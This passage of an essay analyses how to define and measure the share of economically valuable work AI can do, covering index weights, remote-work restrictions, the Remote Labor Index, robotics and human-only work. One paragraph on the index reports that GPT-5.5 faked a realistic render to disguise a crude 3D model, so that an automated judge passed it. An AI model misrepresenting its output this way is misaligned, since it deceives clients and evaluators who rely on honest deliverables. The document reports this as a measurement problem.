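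*Comment on Barnett 2025* argues that the pandemic estimate is too high. The tasks that moved online were probably the easiest to do remotely, so they are weak evidence about the rest, and government stimulus propped up output. The reply also disputes that 0.5 is a lower bound. Barnett's source for that bound is a paper about inflation in developing countries, and its figure seems to be based on intuition. Studies of how American industries use each other's products find values much closer to zero.

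Barnett acknowledges another possible explanation for what happened in the pandemic, which is that many people who worked in person could have worked from home all along with little loss. Barnett replies that automating remote work would greatly affect the economy either way. That is a fair argument about growth, but the two explanations have different implications for coverage. If σ is high, remote work's share of income will grow as AI takes over that work. If many more jobs could have been done remotely all along, remote work's base-year share is already larger than 34%, but the pandemic shows little about how that share will change.

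σ may also change as AI spreads. The reply illustrates this with a model of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers, which both use some remote and some in-person work. Neither firm can easily swap one kind for the other, but customers can switch between the firms. At first they switch to the accountants, so σ for the whole economy is high. Later the accountants' own need for in-person work holds production back, and σ falls below 1. In one version σ starts at about 10, yet output never gets much past 2.3 times its original level. Remote work's share of income rises while σ is above 1 and falls once it is below 1. With current weights, AI could therefore pass the 50% threshold and later drop back below it, without losing any ability.

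Barnett's growth projections also depend on σ. Barnett assumes that the amount of remote work grows 100 to 1,000 times and that about half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs. American GDP then doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10, the value Barnett considers more likely. Over a decade, that would be growth of more than 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second. (The table above shows a smaller increase for σ = 0.5 because its figures don't include workers changing jobs.) In the pessimistic case, where σ is 0.5, AI doubles the size of the economy while covering less than 1% of its work by current weights.

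### Base-year, current and chained weights

Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation, and their terms also work for coverage. A Laspeyres index uses the weights of a base year, while a Paasche index uses the weights of the current year. If 0 is the base year and t is the current year:

**Laspeyres coverage = Σwᵢ₀aᵢₜ ÷ Σwᵢ₀**

**Paasche coverage = Σwᵢₜaᵢₜ ÷ Σwᵢₜ**

In the invented economy, Laspeyres coverage is 56.5% and Paasche coverage is 11.5%. Either measure could apply to Ben Mann's "market basket of jobs", since a basket can keep its original contents or change with the economy.

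With base-year weights, coverage changes only when AI's abilities change, so falling prices can't bring it back under 50% once AI has passed that threshold. But the weights gradually go out of date, and they leave out any job that appeared after the base year.

Current weights include new jobs and reflect what people now spend money on. But if σ is below 1, AI may have to do nearly all the work before coverage reaches half. Suppose AI does its work at a tenth of the old wage and quantities don't change. AI must then cover 91% of the work at base-year prices to reach 50% at current prices. At a hundredth of the old wage, it must cover 99%.

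Current wages may also stop measuring what "economically valuable" seems to mean. Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages eventually settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. A surgeon's hour would then count for more than a cleaner's only if it took more computing to reproduce. Weights based on headcount may change more slowly. Imas, summarising research with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment.

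Chained indices offer a compromise by updating the weights every year and linking the yearly changes together. The United States measures growth in real GDP this way. A chained measure of coverage could add up each year's gains in AI's abilities, using the previous year's weights. A piece of work would then count toward coverage at its price just before AI automated it.

The chained total is no longer a share of anything. Suppose an economy has two occupations of equal size. AI learns to do all of the first, which adds 50 points, and the price of that work then falls by 90%. The second occupation now accounts for 91% of spending, so when AI learns to do it too, it adds 91 points and chained coverage reaches 141%. Chaining is useful for tracking progress from year to year, but 50% has no special meaning on a chained scale.

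### Jobs that didn't exist in the base year

The faster new kinds of work appear, the faster base-year weights go out of date. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier research on automation for treating the set of human tasks as "finite and static". They built a database of new job titles covering eight decades of American work, and report that most people now work in specialties introduced since 1940. The investment firm Apollo titled a chart based on their paper *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist in 1940* (2024).

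A newer paper by the same four economists, *What makes new work different from more work* (MIT Stone Center, 2026), reports that 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. Combined with the older figure, this would mean that around 40% of workers are in jobs introduced between 1940 and 1970. Either new jobs appeared much faster in those decades or the two papers count them differently. If new jobs appeared at a steady pace, a ten-year-old list would omit the jobs of about 4% of workers based on the newer figure and 8% based on the older one. AI could make new jobs appear faster.

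The omission is larger with wage weights because new work tends to pay more. The MIT Stone Center attributes the higher pay to the scarce expertise that new work requires.

Even a small amount of new work can change the result. Suppose ten more people join the hundred in the invented economy to check AI's legal and financial work and take responsibility for its mistakes. They work 40 hours a week at $60 an hour, and AI can do 10% of their job. Their pay adds $24,000 to the weekly wage bill, of which AI covers $2,400. If nothing else changes, coverage is 79,590 ÷ 160,700, or 49.5%, by current weights and still 56.5% by base-year weights.

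New jobs can also raise coverage if AI is good at them. A list of occupations from 1940 would not include computer programmers, so a measure based on it would leave out writing software, which is one of the things AI does best.

### How forecasters fix the year

Some forecasters have dealt with this by putting a date in the definition. Karnofsky (2016) did so for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His definition counts AI as transformative if, unaided and at roughly human cost, it can do the tasks that "currently (in 2016)" account for most full-time jobs worldwide, "and/or over 50% of total world wages". This specifies the year, the threshold and whose work to count. It also allows weighting by either jobs or wages, so AI that passed by wages but failed by jobs, as in the invented economy, would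 still qualify.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks "weighted by 2020 economic value". *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, also weights each task by its share of output in 2020.

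Davidson expects tasks to make up a smaller share of GDP once they are automated, which economists call the Baumol effect. With 2020 weights, the 20% can't shrink. Davidson puts the 20% at about $10 trillion a year, since world GDP is about $100 trillion and workers receive about half of it.

The year is easy to lose or change in retelling. Davidson's post about the research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives it as 2022 in one place and 2020 in another. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs "weighted by economic value", which omits the year and replaces tasks with jobs. Two years would normally make little difference, but 2020 is an odd choice because the pandemic temporarily cut spending on restaurants, travel and other in-person services.

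Davidson lists the arrival of new tasks as a weakness of the measure. In the model's median run, AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2043, when the 2020 weights would be 23 years old. Much older weights can make the threshold meaningless. Davidson suggests that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of them. If tasks are weighted as they were in 1700, machines may have done "most" cognitive work long before anyone built AI.

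The Forecasting Research Institute also uses a fixed year, but for a different purpose. Its definition of AGI compares AI with highly skilled professionals "based on 2025 performance", so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI. The year is therefore part of the pass rule, and the definition leaves open whether occupations that appear after 2025 count. The median expert expects this kind of AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. At the pace of 4–8% a decade, between a tenth and a fifth of workers would by then be in jobs that didn't exist in 2025.

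### Naming the year and reporting both figures

Any claim that AI can do most of the work should state which year its weights come from. A sensible default is the last year before AI noticeably changed pay in the jobs concerned, because later wages already include AI's effects and earlier job lists omit more new jobs. For the Charter, it may not matter much yet whether the weights come from 2018, when OpenAI published it, or 2025. The share of American jobs that people could do from home, for example, barely changed between those years. The choice will matter more as AI takes over more work and changes what that work costs.

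When base-year and current weights give different answers, reporting both is best, along with the share of workers in jobs missing from the base-year list. For the invented economy, the figures are 56.5% at the prices before automation and 11.5% at the prices after it. The first measures how much of people's former work AI can do, and the second measures how much of today's spending goes on that work. A contract or law with a 50% threshold should use the base-year figure, because with current weights an AI company could get back below the threshold just by cutting its prices.

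## Counting only remote or cognitive work

At pre-automation prices, AI can do 56.5% of the work in the invented economy. Most of the rest is roofing, cleaning and lifting patients, which AI can't do without a machine to act through. Many definitions of AGI leave physical work out of the denominator. Some count only cognitive work, others only work on a computer or only remote work, and people often treat the three as the same. METR, for example, notes that people commonly define AGI by "cognitive tasks" and then adopts a definition about "non-physical work".

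### Nurses, teachers and site managers

Work is cognitive if the hard part is noticing, thinking, deciding or communicating. Computer work is work someone does through a screen and keyboard. Remote work is work a person can do without being in a particular place. An analyst who reads secret documents on a computer in a guarded building does computer work that isn't remote, and a tailor who sews at home does remote work that is mostly physical.

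| Job | Cognitive part | Computer part | Remote part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | Assessing patients, explaining treatment, keeping records | Keeping records, ordering tests | Records, advice by phone |
| Teaching | Nearly all of it | Preparing lessons, marking, teaching online | The same, if the pupils can learn without an adult in the room |
| Managing a building site | Nearly all of it | Schedules, budgets, orders | Schedules, budgets, calls to suppliers |

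Construction site managers rarely lift anything, so a definition that counts all cognitive work includes almost their whole job. But they have to walk round the site to check that the concrete has set and the scaffolding is safe, so a definition that counts only remote work includes little more than their paperwork and phone calls. Teaching is harder to classify. Dingel and Neiman counted 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which is plausible for university lecturers but much less plausible for teachers of six-year-olds.

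The count also depends on whether the restriction applies to jobs or to tasks. An analyst who excludes nursing as a physical job also excludes the nurse's judgement about which patient is getting worse, even though this is among the most demanding cognitive work in a hospital.

### The invented economy without physical work

The simplest restriction keeps only the first two occupations, software, finance and law, and office support. They earn $76,000 a week, and AI can do work worth $66,400 of that:

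66,400 ÷ 76,000 = **87.4%**

AI's abilities have not changed, but coverage has risen by 31 points. Coverage is now 85% whether it is weighted by workers or by hours, so the choice of weight hardly matters.

A looser reading of "cognitive" gives a lower figure. Suppose a nurse's 36-hour week consists of 9 hours of record-keeping, 13 hours of assessing and talking to patients, and 14 hours of physical care. AI can do 30% of the job, or 10.8 hours: all the record-keeping and 1.8 hours of the assessing and talking. Suppose also that 40% of building and repair is planning, measuring and working out what has gone wrong, and that the 5% AI can do falls entirely within that 40%.

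| Work in the denominator | Weekly pay | Pay for work AI can do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two occupations | $76,000 | $66,400 | 87.4% |
| Plus nurses' records | $82,075 | $72,475 | 88.3% |
| Plus nurses' other cognitive work | $90,850 | $73,690 | 81.1% |
| Plus cognitive work in building and repair | $100,930 | $74,950 | 74.3% |
| All work | $136,700 | $77,190 | 56.5% |

All five figures are above half, so the boundary doesn't affect whether AI does "most" of the work here. It would matter for a definition such as METR's, which requires "the vast majority". If that means 80%, AI no longer meets the definition once the denominator includes the thinking that builders do.

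To convert a restricted figure back into a share of all work:

**coverage of all work = (share of work inside the boundary × coverage inside) + (share outside × coverage outside)**

In Barnett's classification of O*NET, 34% of tasks are remote. An AI that could do half of those tasks and no others would cover 17% of all tasks (0.5 × 34%). It could accurately be described as doing half of remote work, even though 83% of all tasks would still need a person.

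### Definitions that leave out physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute uses one of the most exact definitions restricted to non-physical work in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as a person.

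Because this definition uses the word "every", it needs no weights across occupations. In the invented economy, restricted coverage of 87.4% wouldn't be enough, because AI can do only 80% of office support. Falling short in one occupation is enough to fail the definition, however many programmers and lawyers the economy has.

LEAP's narrower boundary makes AGI easier to reach, but its 90% threshold makes it harder. If AI could do 90% of the work in the first two occupations and nothing else, it would cover almost exactly half the wage bill ($68,400 of $136,700). The two choices needn't cancel out in a real economy. The five American office groups in the May 2025 figures earn 40% of all pay, so AI that could do 90% of their work and nothing else would cover only 36%.

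The pass rule also requires more skill than the one in the invented economy, since AI has to beat a top professional instead of a median one, but it allows a higher cost. If a clerk earns $25 an hour, AI could cost $125 for the same work and still pass, though few employers would pay that much. The definition is also unclear about some jobs. Keeping a class of teenagers calm takes no physical strength, so it is presumably a non-physical task, but a system without a body may never be able to do it.

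Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

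These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%), so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people. The panel was also forecasting something harder than AI that can do most non-physical work, and it made no forecast about physical work, so quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AI that can do most economically valuable work misstates their forecast.

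Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* also covers only non-physical tasks. It has five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and METR reports that it put the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time at the lowest. Higher levels require AI to match or beat more skilled people, but the same kinds of work count at every level, so an AI could reach the top level without being able to do any physical work.

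A less formal milestone is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a company can hire much as it would a new remote employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. The agent learns the company's software, exchanges messages with colleagues and works alone on a project for weeks. The unit of measurement is a whole job, including the conversations and changes of plan that a list of tasks may omit. But the phrase doesn't specify how many jobs the agent must be able to fill, so it describes a kind of product better than a share of the economy.

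Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test is also implicitly limited to remote work, since an employer can mistake the agent for a person only if they never meet. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do from home account for about 46% of American wages. If Mann's basket contains all American jobs, an AI that passed in every one of those jobs would still fall just short of the 50% threshold. If the basket contains only remote jobs, the test is much easier to pass than "50% of money-weighted jobs" suggests.

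### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects to try to measure how much remote work AI can do now. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, created the index together. Scale AI describes freelance projects as complete pieces of work with a clear brief and price.

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork and removed those that need physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client. They also removed those where nobody can judge the result straight away, such as improving a website's search ranking. They then hired 358 experienced freelancers to supply past work, at an average of $41 a project. They checked and anonymised the 550 projects they received, added a few dozen from other sources, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories.

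The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and about $633. The projects include five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, floor plans and furniture layouts for a flat, a browser game, and an interactive map of happiness around the world.

The AI gets the same brief and files as the freelancer and is told not to ask questions. Three people then independently compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

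When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupt files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, and in one case an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

Scores have since risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in July 2026, while *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives the best score that month as 16.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, according to Anthropic's figures reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

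| Date | Best model | Projects completed | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, about 21.3% |

The rise is due partly to better models and partly to more generous test conditions. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. By the time of the Fable 5 test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. This is a fairer test of what AI can do, since a client who would pay a freelancer $200 might well spend $50 on AI. But the 2025 scores are lower than they would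 have been under the newer conditions.

The score depends heavily on having people as judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic render of its 3D model of a bathroom. The actual 3D model was crude and had no textures, but a judge had to open the file to find out.

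Projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. The models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. So AI won't necessarily be able to do short projects before long ones.

### What 41% of the projects amounts to

The automation rate counts every project equally, whether a client paid $50 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects each agent completed. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, about half its automation rate. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180. One or two projects could change that order because the sums are small, but weighting projects by price instead of counting them equally can affect results within remote work, as well as across the economy.

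A further measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation", tracks how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if clients use AI wherever it succeeds at a lower price:

**autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable price for each project ÷ sum of the human prices)**

If an AI can do a $200 project acceptably for $20, the client saves $180. If every AI fails, the client pays the freelancer and saves nothing. Autoflation uses a fixed set of projects, so it works like a price index with base-year weights. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking which ones failed, so real clients would save less.

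The RLI's projects are not a representative sample of remote work. The index leaves out tutoring and project management, which are often remote but involve talking to clients or colleagues. It also leaves out most writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects when Mazeika and colleagues chose the categories. Leaving out tutoring and project management probably raises the score, while leaving out most writing probably lowers it, and the index can't show which effect is larger.

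In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) object that the projects are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a digital profession. An architect, for example, has to find out what the client wants before there is a brief to follow. The freelancers whose work is in the index presumably did some of this too, but the AI is given the finished brief.

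Even if the Remote Labor Index (RLI) represented all remote work, a score of 41.3% would cover only 14% of all tasks, because people can do only 34% of tasks remotely. A perfect score would cover 34%. Progress on the RLI is strong evidence that AI can do more kinds of computer work, but no score on it could show that AI does most of the work in the economy.

### Robots

To do the rest of the work, AI would need machines that can act in the physical world. Factories have used industrial robots for decades, but these mostly repeat a few movements in surroundings arranged to suit them, so a robot that welds car doors can't also fix a leaking pipe. A general-purpose robot would have to do many different jobs in places built for people.

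AI models are getting better at the control side of this problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". In RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a model controls two simulated robot arms, Hinchcliffe reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable is a general language model, so its score suggests that skills learned from text and images carry over to handling objects. But real robots can wear out or drop a patient, and whether one meets the pass rule also depends on the price and reliability of its hardware.

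If robots raised AI's share of building and repair in the invented economy from 5% to 50%, wage-weighted coverage would rise from 56.5% to 64.8%. Coverage by number of workers would rise from 44.5% to 53.5%, crossing the threshold. Coverage of the first two occupations would stay at 87.4%. A restricted definition doesn't measure this kind of progress, even though the change would affect a fifth of the workforce.

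### Whether to restrict the denominator

The usual reason for leaving out physical work is that AGI is supposed to be about intelligence. If an AI knew exactly how to rewire a house but no company had built it a good enough hand, the limit would be in the hardware rather than the AI's intelligence. But rewiring a house also takes judgement about what is behind the wall and how hard to pull, and a definition that excludes electricians' work excludes that judgement too. RoboDojo Sim tests some of this skill without any hardware, so it can be measured separately.

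A better argument is that remote work alone could transform the economy. Barnett's estimates of the effect of automating it range from doubling American GDP to increasing it more than tenfold. Remote work also includes much of the research that could lead to better robots, and METR suggests that AGI might produce robots able to do virtually all physical tasks. A government that waited for AI to do most physical work might therefore act too late. Mazeika and colleagues add that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have general enough skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. That is plausible for new desk jobs, but displaced office workers might move into care or construction instead.

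These are good reasons to track remote work, but the Charter's definition isn't limited to it, because OpenAI wrote "work", where Google wrote "cognitive tasks". Suppose AI did all desk work for almost nothing, and nearly everyone earned a living by building, nursing or cooking. Few of them would agree that AI could outperform humans at most economically valuable work, since it couldn't do their jobs. Someone weighting jobs by their old wages could reply that desk work used to earn more than half of all pay. That is true in the invented economy, where the first two occupations earned 56% of the pay, but not in the United States, where jobs that people can do from home account for 37% of employment and 46% of wages.

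A milestone restricted to some kinds of work needs its own name, such as "most remote work", and a figure for the share of all work it includes. Readers can use that figure to convert coverage of the restricted category into coverage of all work. In the United States, an AI that covered 87% of remote work and no other work would cover about 32% of all jobs, or 40% of all wages.

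## Work valued because a human does it

Better robots may eventually let AI fix roofs and clean offices. AI could still be unable to replace people in other work, however good the machines get, because buyers pay partly for having a person do it. One test is whether buyers would pay less if they learned that a machine had produced exactly the same result. A diner who prefers human waiters because the restaurant's robot spills soup will probably accept the robot once it stops spilling, but a diner who comes to chat with the waiter may not.

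If this work stays in the denominator, it limits how high coverage can go. To take it out, someone has to decide how much of each job it makes up.

### Why buyers might want a person

The law requires a person for some work. An AI might weigh evidence better than twelve jurors or a judge, but its verdict would have no legal force. A legislature could quickly change this requirement, which is a matter of legal standing rather than taste.

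Authenticity matters when people are paying partly for a thing's origin. Many people pay more for a live concert than for a recording, even if the recording sounds better, and more for a handmade bowl than for a rounder factory-made one.

In therapy and pastoral care, people may want a relationship as well as advice. A family may value a priest's company at a deathbed because the priest is also mortal and chose to come.

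Finally, human work can confer status. Having a personal chef sets a family apart because a chef can cook for only a few households, whereas anyone can copy software. Ruan lists "positional goods" (things people value because others lack them) among what may stay scarce after AGI, along with human attention, care and legitimacy.

### What AI researchers were told to ignore

In their survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The question about occupations included the same instruction.

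The instruction removes only certain aspects of a job from the denominator. For a juror, it excludes eligibility to serve but still counts following the testimony and deciding whether a witness is lying. A machine that did those things better and more cheaply than a person would count as able to do a juror's work, even though no court would let it serve.

The survey needed this exclusion because both of its milestones require machines to do everything. Without it, a single role reserved for humans, such as serving on a jury, could keep the milestones from ever being met. A definition that says "most" doesn't need the exclusion. If work valued because a human does it makes up 5% of the value of all work, AI could still reach 95% coverage with that work included in the total.

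Respondents largely had to decide for themselves what "intrinsically" covers. Jury eligibility depends on the law, so if that counts as intrinsic, a patient's wish for a human therapist might too. Respondents who excluded a therapist's warmth from the job were forecasting an easier milestone than those who excluded only the licence.

### Three ways to count it

Suppose a quarter of the pay in nursing and in shops, kitchens and cleaning pays for human presence. That is $6,075 a week for the nurses and $2,800 for the other group. The total is $8,875, or 6.5% of the economy's wage bill. If AI can do none of this part, the work it can do is still worth $77,190.

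| Treatment | Pay in the denominator | Pay for work AI can do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include human presence as work AI can't do | $136,700 | $77,190 | 56.5% |
| Split each job and leave out the human presence | $127,825 | $77,190 | 60.4% |
| Leave out both occupations | $101,200 | $67,660 | 66.9% |

Leaving out whole occupations is easy but crude. It excludes a nurse's record-keeping and a cleaner's mopping along with the companionship they provide. AI can already do $9,530 of the excluded work.

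Splitting each job is closest to the survey's instruction. If human presence makes up a share h of the denominator and AI can do none of it, then:

**coverage without human presence = coverage with it ÷ (1 − h)**

It is hard to find h because wage statistics don't record how much of a nurse's pay is for being human. Hours are even harder to split, because a nurse is present for the whole shift. If a quarter of the hours in these two occupations counted as human presence, excluding that quarter would raise coverage measured by hours from 46.3% to 50.6%, which crosses the threshold.

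The economist Alex Imas suggests asking buyers how much they value the human part of a job. In a podcast interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he gives the example of a doctor who fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. Researchers could offer patients one version of the service done entirely by machines and another in which a doctor still delivers the diagnosis. The extra amount patients would pay for the second version is the value of the human part. Imas says nobody has the data to sort jobs this way.

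### Whether people pay more for human work

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that go to people merely because they are human, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They argue that such jobs will survive only if people can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when machines have an equal or better record, and have enough income to pay for human services. They doubt that the first two conditions are safe assumptions, because a robot priest could make small deliberate mistakes to pass as human, and artificial judges might be more accurate and less biased than human ones.

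Many people say they prefer human work when asked. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human than for work made by AI, though their answers didn't commit them to paying.

Two experiments with real stakes found no such premium. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written. They told half the readers that AI wrote it and led the rest to believe that the author was Jason Brown, an acclaimed writer. They then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

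People who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the money and time they offered differed by only 1.1% and 1.7%, both well within chance. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made no significant difference to what they offered. Participants had already read half the story when they made their offers, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI label would have stopped them from starting it.

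Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and AI designed other games alone. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a game instead of a basic version of it. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

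The 0.8-cent change is about 2% of the 37 cents that buyers in the first study offered for a human-designed game. The paper's significance test implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents, so a moderate premium is still possible. The "human" games were also partly made by AI, and people played them for only about a minute. The experiment therefore tests how much people value a human designer, which may be less than they value something made by hand.

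Buyers also seemed unable to tell the AI's games from people's. When they weren't told who had designed a game, they put the chance that it was human-designed at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for people's. For such products, a premium for human work would depend on reliable labels.

Evidence of a premium is stronger for art, where status matters more. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. (Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which doesn't quite match.) But exclusivity can raise prices without a human artist. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered about twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it.

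People also choose humans over AI for comfort somewhat more often than not. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful events, such as a father's death, and to choose repeatedly between a sympathetic message from a person and one from AI. People chose the human about 57% of the time in a study of 152 adults and 58% in a study of 196 students, yet rated the AI messages nearly a point higher on a seven-point scale. In a third study, where the human messages were better, people chose the human 62% of the time.

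Participants chose a human 57% of the time, which is a weak preference, and they gave up nothing by doing so. But the messages came from strangers, so the studies are weak evidence of what clients would pay to keep a therapist they have known for years. Imas's complaint about missing data matters most for nursing, teaching and therapy, which employ far more people than painting does.

In another study, Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about using AI to automate 940 occupations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, people supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58% if AI did the job better and more cheaply. The study's abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), says 12% stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally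 repugnant. On a seven-point scale of repugnance, automating the work of clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17.

The 12% counts each occupation equally, so it doesn't show how many workers or how much pay those occupations account for. It also measures what people think society should allow, not what they would pay for, and someone who never goes to church may still object to a robot priest.

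### Whether human work could keep "most" out of reach

Human presence would stop AI from ever doing "most" of the work only if it made up more than half of the denominator, and it seems well short of that now. Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, about a third of the jobs in the national employer survey. If a quarter of the value of those jobs came from human presence, as in the invented economy, human presence would account for about 8% of all work, weighted by number of jobs.

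But Imas expects this "relational sector" to grow. As AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, people will have more money left over, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on services where it matters that a human does the work. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors, such as the move from farming to services, to rising incomes rather than changing prices.

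In the invented economy, a 90% cut in the price of everything AI can do would save buyers $69,471 a week. If they spent all of it on human presence, human presence would make up 57% of spending, and AI couldn't do "most" of the work by current weights even if it did everything else. But if they spent less than about 86% of the savings this way, human presence would stay below half of spending.

History gives some reason to doubt that they would spend so much. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, notes in a comment on Imas's essay that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost none of their income on human performers. Machines made existing goods cheaper, but people also invented new things to buy. Comparing rich and poor households today misses this, because both choose from the same range of goods. Imas argues in the essay that demand for relational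 work will keep labour a substantial part of the economy, even if its share falls. In the interview with Patel, though, Imas accepted that labour's share could go to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough.

Restrepo's model supports Trammell on this point, since some work that growth doesn't depend on may stay exclusively human while labour's share of GDP still tends towards zero. Human-only work could then be a tiny part of GDP but a large part of what people earn, so it poses a much bigger problem for a denominator based on wages than for one based on total output. Demand for it also depends on who has money. Korinek and Juelfs warn that if too few nostalgic jobs survive, wages could fall below what people need to live on.

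Either excluding human presence or using base-year weights stops its growth from blocking the threshold. Base-year weights keep it at 6.5% of the invented economy's denominator however much people later spend on it, so coverage can still reach 93.5%.

Excluding work valued because a human does it also makes the milestone depend on a judgement about which preferences for human workers will last. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research suggesting that people's attitudes to AI that expresses empathy can improve with familiarity. An analyst who excluded therapy on the assumption that people would always want a human therapist might have to add it back a few years later.

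Coverage still depends on taste if the work is included. If patients and customers came to value AI's company as much as a person's, AI could provide all $8,875 of human presence, and coverage would rise from 56.5% to 63.0% without any technical progress. The advantage of including the work is that this change would show up in what people buy, so nobody would have to predict it.

When a definition uses "most", the better default is to keep work valued because a human does it in the denominator, with base-year weights, and also to report the figure without it. The case for excluding work is stronger when only the law reserves it for humans, because "outperform humans" seems to be about how well AI does the work, and a rule that jurors must be human is unrelated to how well AI could do the job.

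## One country's workforce or the world's

O*NET describes American jobs, and the wage survey behind most of the actual figures covers American employers, but OpenAI's Charter compares AI with "humans". Anyone who computes coverage from American data has to limit the claim to the United States or show that the answer would be similar elsewhere. The answer would probably differ, because most of the world's workers do different work from Americans, for much less pay.

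### What the world's workers do

In 2022, about 50% of the world's workers were in services, 26% in farming and 24% in industry, according to Intelpoint's *Employment distribution worldwide in 2022*, which uses World Bank data. In the United States, fewer than 2% of workers farm and about four in five work in services. If AI could do no farm work, it would have to do about 68% of all other work to cover half of the world's work, weighted by number of workers.

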